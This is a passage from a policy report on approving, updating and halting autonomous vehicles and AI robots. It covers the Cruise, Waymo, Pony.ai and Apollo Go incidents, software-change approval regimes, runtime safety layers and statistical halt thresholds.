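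Testing the location software alone would have found nothing wrong. Testing the diagnostic check might also have missed the fault, which occurred only under what Pony.ai called a very rare combination of conditions. Shutting down after a location fault could be reasonable with a test driver ready to take the wheel, but this car had no test driver. At an assumed 20 miles per hour, a car covers about 22 metres in two and a half seconds, and a remote assistant could hardly have understood the problem in that time.

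Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated every affected vehicle the next day, without needing any regulator's approval. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit in December, according to Insurance Journal (2022). In February 2022 NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the software had a safety defect, and on March 3, four months after the update, the company filed a recall covering three vehicles. IoT World Today's *Pony.ai Recalls Three Vehicles With Autonomous Driving software* quotes the regulator calling it the first recall of an automated driving system. NHTSA also opened a query about how the company had reported the crash.

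### What suppliers tell the integrator

Suppliers often develop a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the main standard on electronic faults in cars, lets them do this if they write down their assumptions of use, such as the supply voltage, the car's top speed and how quickly the rest of the car reacts to a warning. The integrator then has to compare each assumption with the real vehicle. If one doesn't hold, either the vehicle or the part has to change.

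An interface contract makes the assumptions more precise by stating what a part will do if it receives the right inputs. For example, a detector's supplier might promise that the detector will report any adult less than 50 metres away within a tenth of a second, provided the camera delivers 20 sharp images a second and the street lighting exceeds a stated level. If the camera slows to 10 images a second in cold weather, the promise no longer applies, although nobody has changed the detector. For a neural network, the promise can only be statistical, and it holds only for scenes similar to those in the tests.

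The two companies also agree who will analyse which hazards, who will keep the test records and who must report a defect to whom. The integrator can then audit the supplier by inspecting its development process and a sample of its evidence. An audit can show whether the supplier checked its stated assumptions, but is less likely to reveal assumptions that neither company thought to write down.

Suppliers also have commercial reasons to withhold details. When British officials raised the idea of approving a driving system separately from the car, they said the difficulties included withheld information and requirements split between two companies. They suggested that both companies share requirements for safety management and that testers still validate the system in actual vehicles, so a separate approval would not replace a test of the whole car (GlobalAutoRegs). The European Commission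 has proposed dividing design duties from operating duties, so that a fleet operator would not be responsible for software it didn't write and a manufacturer would not be responsible for a depot it doesn't run.

End-to-end systems avoid some of these problems because they use a single AI model, so there is no handover between a detector and a planner where assumptions could go unnoticed. But this also means an assessor cannot check what the detector passed on. Japan's paper on such systems adds that engineers may be unable to reproduce a failure, which would make it difficult to show that an update had fixed it.

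### When another company supplies the robot's AI model

Suppose a European company builds a humanoid robot around a foundation model, a large AI model that another company trained for many uses. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the robot maker is responsible for the finished robot and can't transfer that duty to the model's supplier. The supplier takes on a manufacturer's duties of its own if it separately sells software as a safety component, such as software that detects people and stops the robot. A model that only plans how to fold shirts would not normally count as a safety component.

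The AI Act helps robot makers somewhat by requiring developers of general-purpose AI models to give companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and can't do. Most open-source models are exempt, and a robot model may also fall outside the rule. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video, so a model that produces only joint movements might not qualify. The Act also requires written agreements between makers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers, but that requirement probably doesn't apply directly to robots because the EU moved machinery out of most of the Act in July 2026.

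If a defect in the model makes the robot defective and the robot injures someone, a new EU directive on product liability lets the victim claim the whole loss from either the robot maker or the model's supplier. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. Neither company can use a contract to escape liability to the victim, but the supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the robot's design or in the robot maker's instructions.

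Contracts mainly decide which company ultimately bears the cost. Under standard terms, AI suppliers often provide the model "as is" and limit their liability to roughly what the customer has paid. A robot maker that pays $200,000 a year for a model and owes an injured worker $2 million might then recover only a tenth of that from the supplier. A large manufacturer can negotiate better terms, but a start-up may have to accept the standard ones.

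The contract also has to cover changes to the model. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may replace or retire it, and the robot maker then has to revalidate its robot on a date it didn't choose. A careful robot maker would ask for a fixed version, long notice before the supplier withdraws it, and access to the model's records after an accident.

### Which changes need a new approval

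Regulators differ widely in how they treat software changes. The table covers one common case, an AI model retrained to do the same job in the same conditions.

| Regime | Does the retrained model need fresh approval? | Who judges this first? |
|---|---|---|
| California deployment permit | No, if it adds no undisclosed function | The company |
| UN vehicle type approval | It depends on how the change affects what the authority approved | The company, under an audited procedure |
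| EU machinery with a notified body's certificate | Yes, if the change could affect compliance | The company |
| American medical devices | Yes, if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | The company |

The California DMV's list of seven changes that need approval does not include new software, so a robotaxi company could replace all its driving software without approval. It could also fit a different lidar to the same vehicle model. But it must notify the department within ten business days of changes to its contact details or its remote assistants.

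The state's rules push companies to update their software. A maker must certify that it will provide updates at least once a year, or as needed to improve safety, and that it has a process for keeping its maps current. If customers own the cars, the maker must prevent the cars from driving themselves until they have the available updates. The department can act immediately against undisclosed functions, but that power wouldn't cover an update that makes an existing function worse. The department can demand the software version number after an incident, and may only then learn that a new release was on the road.

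UN Regulation 156 covers how carmakers manage software updates. The maker needs a software update management system, which the approval authority audits and certifies for up to three years. Before each update, the maker must work out and record whether it affects any approved system or adds or alters a function. The maker must also ensure that a failed installation leaves the car in a safe state. The European Union has added Regulation 156 to its requirements for approving whole vehicles.

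Regulation 185, once it takes effect, will set the safety standard for the driving itself, which Regulation 156 doesn't cover. UN vehicle regulations normally require the maker to notify the authority when it modifies an approved type, and the authority then decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. The UN working paper that rules out learning on the road would have makers deliver retrained models under Regulation 156 (GlobalAutoRegs). Taken strictly, the paper's requirement for a new assessment would apply to every retraining, and some governments are looking for an alternative. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, from training data to change control and monitoring, so that authorities wouldn't have to re-approve each model update.

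Under EU law, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a robot or other machine becomes its legal manufacturer and must assess it again. A modification is substantial if the original maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. A factory that retrains a robot to move faster near people could therefore take on the maker's duties. An update that the original maker planned is not a substantial modification, which gives the maker a reason to describe its future updates broadly in the technical file.

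### Approving changes before the maker makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed process for planned changes. Under a law passed in 2022, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new application.

In its guidance for AI devices, the FDA asks for three documents. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, because two updates that are harmless on their own may interact badly. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan for updating software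 that detects strokes on brain scans couldn't add tumour detection.

A vehicle regulator could use the same method for a cyclist detector. The plan might let the company retrain it every month on new images if each new version detects cyclists at least as far away and at least as quickly as the approved version in daylight, darkness and rain. The company would have to test each new version in simulation with the existing planner, release it to 5% of the fleet first, and return to the old version if hard braking increased. A new camera or a move into snowy cities would need a separate application.

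Plans of this kind seem best suited to parts whose performance can be measured, and least suited to an end-to-end driving model. A regulator can approve tests in advance only if it knows what a good result looks like, and no standard set of tests covers all of driving. A medical AI device often has a narrow task and a set of scans with known answers to test it on, but a driving model's output changes what other road users do next, so replaying old recordings won't reveal all of its effects.

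### Checks that run after approval

Another possibility is to put a fixed safety layer around an AI model that changes often. Engineers have long paired a complex controller with a simpler, better-tested one that can override it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to robots whose AI models choose their actions. Its software checks whether the robot may use a particular skill in a particular place, then monitors the action as it runs. It can interrupt the action, return the robot to an earlier state or let a person take over.

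The software was tested in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. It blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that check an action before it starts blocked about as many. But when conditions changed during an action, the simulated robot continued unsafely in every case without the monitoring and in 22.2% of cases with it. The software recovered successfully in 90.7% of the trials that measured recovery.

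These results are useful for an early design, but continuing unsafely in more than a fifth of cases would be far too often near people. A simulation also can't show how well the method would work with worn joints and dirty sensors. Software can move a physical robot's arm back to where it was, but it can't reverse every effect of the movement, such as spilled hot soup.

The layer appeals to approvers because it can stay the same while the AI model changes. An assessor could examine the layer thoroughly and look at it again only when someone modifies it. But the layer also depends on assumptions about which sensors are working and what counts as a safe state. Pony.ai's diagnostic check was a run-time safeguard too, and its false alarm caused the crash. An approver would need to know how many dangerous actions the layer blocks, but also how often it stops a robot wrongly and what happens when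 it does.

### Re-approving the product or approving the process

People who want regulators to re-approve each significant change argue that the existing evidence comes from the old version. Retraining may improve a model on average but make it worse in a rare situation, and it would take millions of miles of driving for this to show in crash statistics. The maker may also be wrong to think it has fixed a problem. In Austin, Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company updated its software to prevent it.

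Small changes can also add up, even if none of them looks significant. If each of 20 updates makes a detector miss 2% more pedestrians than the previous version did, the final version will miss about 49% more than the one the regulator approved. A company that compares each release only with the previous one might never notice. Whoever approves the updates, each release should also be compared with the original version.

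The main argument for approving the process rather than each release is speed. If a company released software every month and a regulator took 60 days to review each release, two would always be waiting. While a fix waited, the cars would have to park or keep driving with a known fault. Pony.ai repaired its defect in a day, and the public would probably have gained little if the three cars had kept the old code during a review. Reviewing every release could also leave officials too busy with trivial changes to study the important ones.

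A regulator that approves only the process, though, no longer has a set moment at which it can refuse a particular release. The European Commission's October proposals would partly make up for this by feeding problems found on the road into a review of the approval (GlobalAutoRegs), but that review would come after the new software was already in use on public roads. The European Union already requires makers to document that a driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, so an authority has grounds to ask about later releases.

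Whether a change needs a new review should depend on what the original approval assumed. New sensors, new driving conditions, a different role for remote staff or a change to the safety layer can each undermine the evidence for the whole system, which justifies a new review. Retraining a component whose performance can be measured could follow a plan that the regulator has already approved. Urgent fixes could be released immediately and reviewed afterwards. California could move towards this with little effort by requiring companies to report every release and its version number, so that officials could at least connect a series of incidents to a change.

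The company would still be the first to classify each change, and it would save time and money by calling a change minor. Regulators could discourage mislabeling by fully examining a few supposedly minor releases each year.

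## Who has stopped fleets in practice, and how fast

Companies have usually been the first to pull their own driverless cars off the road after an alarming incident, often within a day or two. California's DMV has stepped in less often, but it has twice stopped rides that a company was still offering. It suspended Cruise's whole driverless service in October 2023 and barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

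### Cruise, 2023

The first limit on Cruise came in August 2023, when it agreed to the DMV's request to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise would run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while the department investigated. San Francisco had complained about seven months earlier, in January, about driverless cars that blocked traffic.

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her, braked and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at 7 miles per hour. Engineers who examined the crash for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

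Cruise and the state disagree about what officials saw the next day. According to the DMV's order, which VentureBeat quotes, Cruise showed the department and the Highway Patrol footage that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that the car had moved again. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. The Robot Report noted that Cruise maintained it had played the complete video several times at the meeting.

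Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but that bad internet connections had probably interrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise was paying the firm, so the finding about intent deserves some caution. The finding that Cruise kept quiet about the dragging is more convincing, because it damaged the firm's own client.

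On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit with immediate effect, and a parallel order suspended its driverless testing permit. The State Assembly's hearing paper says at one point that the department "revoked" Cruise's permit, but California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says "suspended". California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*.

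The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash and 11 days after receiving the full video. A repeat of the accident was unlikely in that time. Cruise later told NHTSA that a similar collision might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 400 cars each drove 100 miles a day (assumed figures), they would cover 880,000 miles in 22 days, with about a 1% to 9% chance of a repeat. But the estimate is Cruise's own, and the DMV had to decide before Cruise published it.

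Two days after the order, Cruise stopped its driverless cars throughout the United States, saying it needed to earn back public trust. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars. It never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024.

Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the loss of its permits and of public trust cost General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission for withholding information and $1.5 million to NHTSA over crash reports that left out the dragging. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

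### Waymo on freeways, 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such incidents followed on April 19. The next day Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing them. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. This chronology comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June. The April restriction seems not to have been public before then.

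On May 18, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A passenger posted a video the next day, and SFist (2026) quotes his account of a car that drove through cones, swerved near huge trucks and sped away from the police. The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. On May 21, Waymo suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026).

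The April and May incidents may add up to 13, the number NHTSA cited. Waymo said its cars safely get through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Over the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, that would be about 380,000 encounters, or one known freeway failure for every 29,000 encounters. Most of those encounters were presumably on ordinary streets, so the failure rate on freeways must have been higher.

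Waymo's Safety Board, the executives who approve its releases, asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driverless freeway driving. The federal deadline for reporting a defect starts only once the maker has identified it, and the board took three weeks after the May incidents to decide there was one. The delay probably did little harm because Waymo had restricted freeway driving in the meantime, as NHTSA confirmed in its reply to the company, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

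Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. Public rides resumed on July 29, beginning in Phoenix, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones better, slow down when they might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

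The problem came back on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said those on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

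The DMV saw a pattern and, on November 11, barred Waymo from all driverless operation and testing on California freeways, using its power to act immediately against an imminent hazard. Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The order became public only on November 17, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

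It is unclear whether the state had already restricted Waymo in May. The department's spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", but did not say who imposed the restrictions. Waymo had told Quartz (2026) that it restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified state and federal regulators. The California State Assembly's hearing paper for June 8 lists formal DMV action against only Cruise and Pony.ai, which suggests Waymo's account is right.

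According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" within their operating domain before it can return to freeways in California. That wording is broad enough to cover most freeway driving. By early December, neither the DMV nor Waymo had announced a hearing or a return date. If Waymo requested a hearing on the last day allowed, the DMV had until about December 7 to hold it.

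### The cases compared

Uber halted its self-driving tests in March 2018, the day after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. Five days before the crash, an employee had warned executives by email that the company's test cars were in accidents too often. Pony.ai lost its driverless testing permit in 2021 after a crash caused by a rounding error. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo tightened its weather limits across the affected fleet that day.

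The table also includes Waymo's trouble with school buses in Austin, where nobody stopped the cars.

| Case | First known warning | Halt or limit | Who acted | What they knew | How wide | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | March 13, employee's email | March 19 | Uber; Arizona's governor a week later | A test car had killed a pedestrian | All its self-driving tests on public roads | Uber resumed limited tests in December |
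| Pony.ai, 2021 | October 28, crash | December | California DMV | The company had reported the crash | Driverless tests in California | Permission to test with a safety driver by late 2022 |
| Cruise, August 2023 | January, San Francisco's complaints | August | Cruise, at the DMV's request | Cars had blocked emergency crews, and one had hit a fire engine | Half the San Francisco fleet | The October suspension replaced it |
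| Cruise, October 2023 | October 2, crash | October 24 | California DMV; Cruise elsewhere on October 26 | The DMV had the full video from October 13 | Driverless cars in California, then nationwide | The driverless service never returned in California |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | Start of the 2025 school year | None | Austin's school district asked; Waymo declined | Bus cameras had recorded repeated violations | None | Not applicable |
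| Waymo and floods, April 2026 | April 20, flooded road | April 20 | Waymo | One empty car had met a flood | Tighter weather limits across the fleet | Waymo intended a later software fix |
| Waymo on freeways, April 2026 | April 11, first incident | April 20 | Waymo | Six incidents in closed construction zones | Freeway driving, to an unpublished extent | Waymo changed how it handled closures |
| Waymo on freeways, May 2026 | May 18, seven incidents | May 19 | Waymo | Its earlier changes had not been enough | All its US freeway rides | Software update; public rides from July 29 |
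| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | November 5, three cars | November 11 | California DMV; Waymo elsewhere the same day | The fault had returned after a recall | California freeways, then all its freeway rides | No announced end by early December |

The DMV's halt came six days after the Burlingame incident, which is quick for a government agency, but seven months after the first construction-zone incident in Phoenix. The longer count is a little unfair to California, since the April incidents happened in Arizona and Waymo itself stopped freeway rides in May. But it includes the period when Waymo's cars were back on California's freeways with a fault that the company thought it had fixed.

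Waymo stopped its cars quickly in April and May, but it also decided when they could return. Its April restriction didn't prevent the May incidents four weeks later, and the next publicly known construction-zone incident came 99 days after public freeway rides resumed in July. A company has the same commercial reasons for optimism when it judges a fix as when it approves a release. In California, the November order gives the decision about when cars can return to the DMV, which may be the order's most useful effect.

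Waymo also responded more slowly in November than in May. It restricted freeway driving one day after the seven incidents of May 18, but apparently continued freeway rides for six days after the incident near Burlingame, until the state acted. The company has not explained the difference. It may have needed time to investigate, or considered three cars at one closure less serious than the seven incidents in May.

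### Who had the information

Each company learned about its own failures first, because its cars record their surroundings. The DMV had the legal power to stop Cruise on October 3, but it lacked the full video. Austin's school district had good video evidence but no authority over the cars.

In November 2026 the state had evidence that was hard to dispute. The Highway Patrol had been on the scene when the Waymo car tried to pass its vehicles, and there was public video of the incident. This may be partly why the DMV acted sooner than it did with Cruise. The new rules also allowed it to restrict a permit instead of suspending it.

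Federal regulators did not order any of these halts. NHTSA received Waymo's recall report in June, after the company had already restricted freeway driving.

There are too few cases here to calculate how often companies or regulators act in time. Most of them come from California because it has long had many driverless cars, issues permits that it can suspend, and publishes more than most states do. All the cases involve road vehicles, so they provide little evidence about who would stop a humanoid robot in a factory.

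The public record probably also makes companies look worse than they are. Waymo's April restriction became public only through a recall report, and even the DMV's November order stayed out of the news for six days. A company that stops its cars after a small problem and fixes it may never have to tell anyone. If many such halts happen, companies catch more faults than the table suggests. But companies may also have ignored warnings without anyone being hurt, and those cases stay hidden too.

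### Why a halt in one state spread

California's orders have no force in other states, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the day of the November order. Cruise stopped its cars outside California within two days of its suspension.

Cars in different states run much the same software, and six of the earlier incidents had happened in Phoenix. A company that knows this has a safety reason to stop its cars everywhere.

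The company also has a legal reason to pause more widely. If a Cruise car had hit a road worker in Phoenix the day after California found an imminent hazard, the worker's lawyers would have asked why the company was still driving there. A wider pause may also help restore trust with regulators, whose cooperation the company needs to return to the road. This must have been especially important for Cruise, because the DMV had accused it of withholding information as well as running unsafe cars.

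In both cases the company's voluntary pause matched the scope of the California order fairly closely, which suggests that a narrower order leads to a narrower pause. Cruise lost permission for all driverless driving and stopped it nationwide. Waymo lost permission for freeways and stopped only freeway rides, while its surface-street service kept providing more than half a million trips a week.

Other states can't count on a company to extend one state's halt to them. The company might argue that a fault depends on local road markings, or that its cars in another state run a newer release. Extending a halt also means that one state's mistake could interrupt service across the country. That disruption is modest when the company chooses to extend the halt, because it can limit or reverse its own pause whenever it thinks the evidence doesn't apply elsewhere.

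### A numerical trigger for a halt

Most of these halts depended on someone's judgement after an incident. A company and its regulator could instead agree in advance how many incidents would stop a service, so that optimism would be less likely to delay a halt.

Suppose a fleet normally has 0.2 serious events a week, or one every five weeks. If the events are independent and the rate is steady, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of three or more is

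P(3 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2) ≈ 0.00115

Three or more serious events would occur by chance in the same week about once in 17 years, so a company that halted its fleet after three in a week would have few false alarms.

But the same rule can be slow to detect a real fault. The table shows what happens if a bad software release raises the rate from 0.2 to 1 event a week.

| Events in a week that trigger a halt | False alarms at the normal rate | Average wait for a halt at five times the normal rate |
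|---|---|---|
| 2 | One week in 57 | 4 weeks |
| 3 | One week in about 900 | 12 weeks |
| 4 | One week in about 18,000 | 53 weeks |

With a threshold of three, the fleet would have about 12 serious events before the halt. A threshold of two would catch the fault after about four, but would also raise roughly one false alarm a year. For serious injuries, the lower threshold looks better. Even more false alarms may be acceptable if each leads to a brief restriction, such as keeping cars off freeways for a few days.

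A company also has to redo the calculation as its fleet grows. If the number of cars doubles and each is as safe as before, the expected count rises to 0.4 a week, and three or more events will happen by chance in one week in 126. A company that forgot to adjust the threshold would halt more often only because its fleet had grown.

False alarms become much more common when a company runs many checks. Suppose it tracks 20 kinds of incident, each with an expected 0.2 events a week, and halts if any of them reaches three. Each kind has a 99.885% chance of staying below three in a given week, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.99885 to the 20th power, or about 97.7%. The company would therefore have a false alarm about one week in 44. If it tracked the 20 kinds separately in five cities, with the same expected rate in each, it would make 100 checks a week and have a false alarm about every nine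 weeks.

Checking more often has a similar effect. A weekly check can miss three events between Friday and Monday if they are split across two calendar weeks. A company that checks the latest seven days every day will catch them, but it will also have roughly three times as many false alarms.

The company can compensate by raising the threshold. With 100 checks and a threshold of four, it would have a false alarm about once in 176 weeks, but a fault that multiplied one category's rate by five would take a year on average to reach the threshold. It would probably be better to start an urgent investigation at the lower threshold, and halt the fleet if the company can't explain the incidents within a day or two. Investigators can check whether the incidents have a common cause, which a count doesn't show.

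The assumption that events are independent also fails when they share a cause. The three cars near Burlingame entered the same closure on the same day. Counting cars would have given three events at once, while counting closures would have given only one, or two after the incident with the Highway Patrol. The company and regulator have to choose the counting rule before they know what total it will give.

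A rule that halts a fleet after a set number of incidents would not have stopped Cruise after October 2, because there was only one. A car that drags someone after detecting a collision has shown a dangerous fault the first time it happens. Such a rule therefore works best alongside a short list of events that require an immediate halt after one occurrence, until the company can show that they won't recur.

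The regulator would also need incident counts. California's regular reports cover crashes, mileage and immobilised cars, but they may not include a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything. Unless the state required reports of such near misses, only the company could tell when its fleet had reached the threshold.

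## When stopping is itself dangerous or costly

If a company pauses its service while cars are on the road, they have to stop somewhere, perhaps with passengers inside and traffic behind them. Stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco showed how much harm this can do. If the company pauses before the first trip of the morning, the cars can stay in the depot.

### About 100 cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the internet company Baidu, began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited by Reuters, a traffic officer said 100 or more cars were affected (The Express Tribune, 2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping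 passengers for up to two hours.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the passing traffic. Calls to the number on the rear-seat screen hung up automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only once the in-car emergency system responded, which suggests that it could still drive and had been waiting for help. Another passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button and then left on foot, according to an account republished by the Chinese website FintecDaily.

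Police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis. A driver at 50 miles per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 70 metres to stop, and may not realise at first that the car ahead is standing still.

The cause remains unconfirmed. Police blamed a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than had a fault in their driving software. A July commentary on the Chinese news site iFeng presents the lost connection as fact without giving a source. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish its findings, but Baidu had not explained the failure by early September, according to FintecDaily. A lost connection seems the most likely explanation because so many cars stopped at once, but a shared software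 fault could also have stopped them.

### Four months without service

Customer service confirmed on April 1 that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan. Bloomberg later reported that Apollo Go was suspended there while local authorities investigated. It is unclear whether the city ordered the suspension or Baidu chose it.

On April 14, two weeks after the stoppage, three national ministries told local authorities to inspect their own test programmes and improve their emergency response, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's official notice, *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). The notice does not mention a freeze on permits. Unnamed people quoted by Bloomberg in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) said the freeze prevented companies from adding robotaxis, beginning new tests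 or entering new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

The freeze applied to companies whose cars had not failed. The robotaxi developers Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running. Pony.ai's fleet grew by about 250 cars in two months, to 1,700 in late May, according to Caixin Global (2026). The added cars may have already had permission or gone to other countries.

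China began issuing permits again in July, after an industry-wide review ended in late June. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that one of the first let the developer Momenta run trials in Shenzhen. Residents of Wuhan saw Apollo Go cars on the road again that month, some with safety drivers. iFeng's technology desk reported that by August 3 people could order rides in three districts, though some users in one of them found no cars available. The service avoided the busy city centre. That was a sensible way to restart, but without the findings, the public can't tell what Baidu had to fix first.

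### Driving without remote help

China was already writing its mandatory standard for automated driving when the Wuhan cars stopped. According to the iFeng commentary's paraphrase, the June draft requires a vehicle to respond reasonably with its own equipment when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and not to leave the problem to remote staff.

Regulators approved the final standard on July 30, according to the industry ministry's notice. Xinhua's summary does not mention the requirement, but TechNode reports that the standard covers remote assistance, which suggests that the requirement was kept in some form.

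A car that loses its connection would first have to detect that replies have stopped arriving. Its cameras, lidars and stored map still work, so it can keep driving while it looks for a safe place to pull over. If it was waiting for advice about an obstacle, it has to choose a cautious manoeuvre itself or stay where it is. If staying would leave it on a railway crossing, the software must include a plan for driving off the crossing.

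Assessors can test this much more easily than they can measure a death rate. They can cut the connection while a car is crossing a junction, driving on an elevated road or waiting for an answer, and see where it ends up. They should also cut it for hundreds of simulated cars at once, since a lay-by may be full by the time the tenth car arrives. Passing these tests wouldn't protect a fleet from a fault in the driving software, so it is unclear whether the tests would have prevented the Wuhan stoppage.

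### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars still had power and working sensors. They were programmed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, and they got through more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), and the outage produced many such requests at once. In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, Waymo said the backlog had delayed responses and added to congestion.

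A small shortage of staff can produce a long queue. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a car's request for confirmation, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If a blackout raises demand to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait five minutes, probably at a junction where it blocks other traffic. Asking for confirmation is therefore prudent when a single signal is broken but works badly when every signal in the district is dark.

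Besides the 1,593 long stops and the 53-minute phone hold mentioned earlier, the California State Assembly reports that city dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved. The mayor eventually asked Waymo's chief executive personally, and demanded that the cars leave the streets.

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, probably counted stops as cars when it reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since one car could stop several times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in all its cities two months later. According to SFCTA's account of a March 2026 hearing, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

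Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended rides, and its fleet was back on the roads on Sunday afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025). Cars were still on the streets after the suspension, and Waymo told Smart Cities Dive that it had directed them to pull over and park so it could return them to depots "in waves". It has since updated the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts. At the hearing, it declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff for such emergencies.

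Blackouts are foreseeable. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said that "California loses power all the time", and Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A drill would test staffing and telephone lines as well as software, and the city could find out before an emergency whether anyone answers its calls.

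### Where a vehicle stops

The risk remaining in a minimal risk condition depends on where the car stops. With moderate braking, a car travelling at 60 miles per hour takes about nine seconds and 120 metres to stop in its lane. Reaching the hard shoulder takes longer and requires working steering and a view of the traffic alongside. Driving to the next exit may take several minutes and requires most of the driving system to work.

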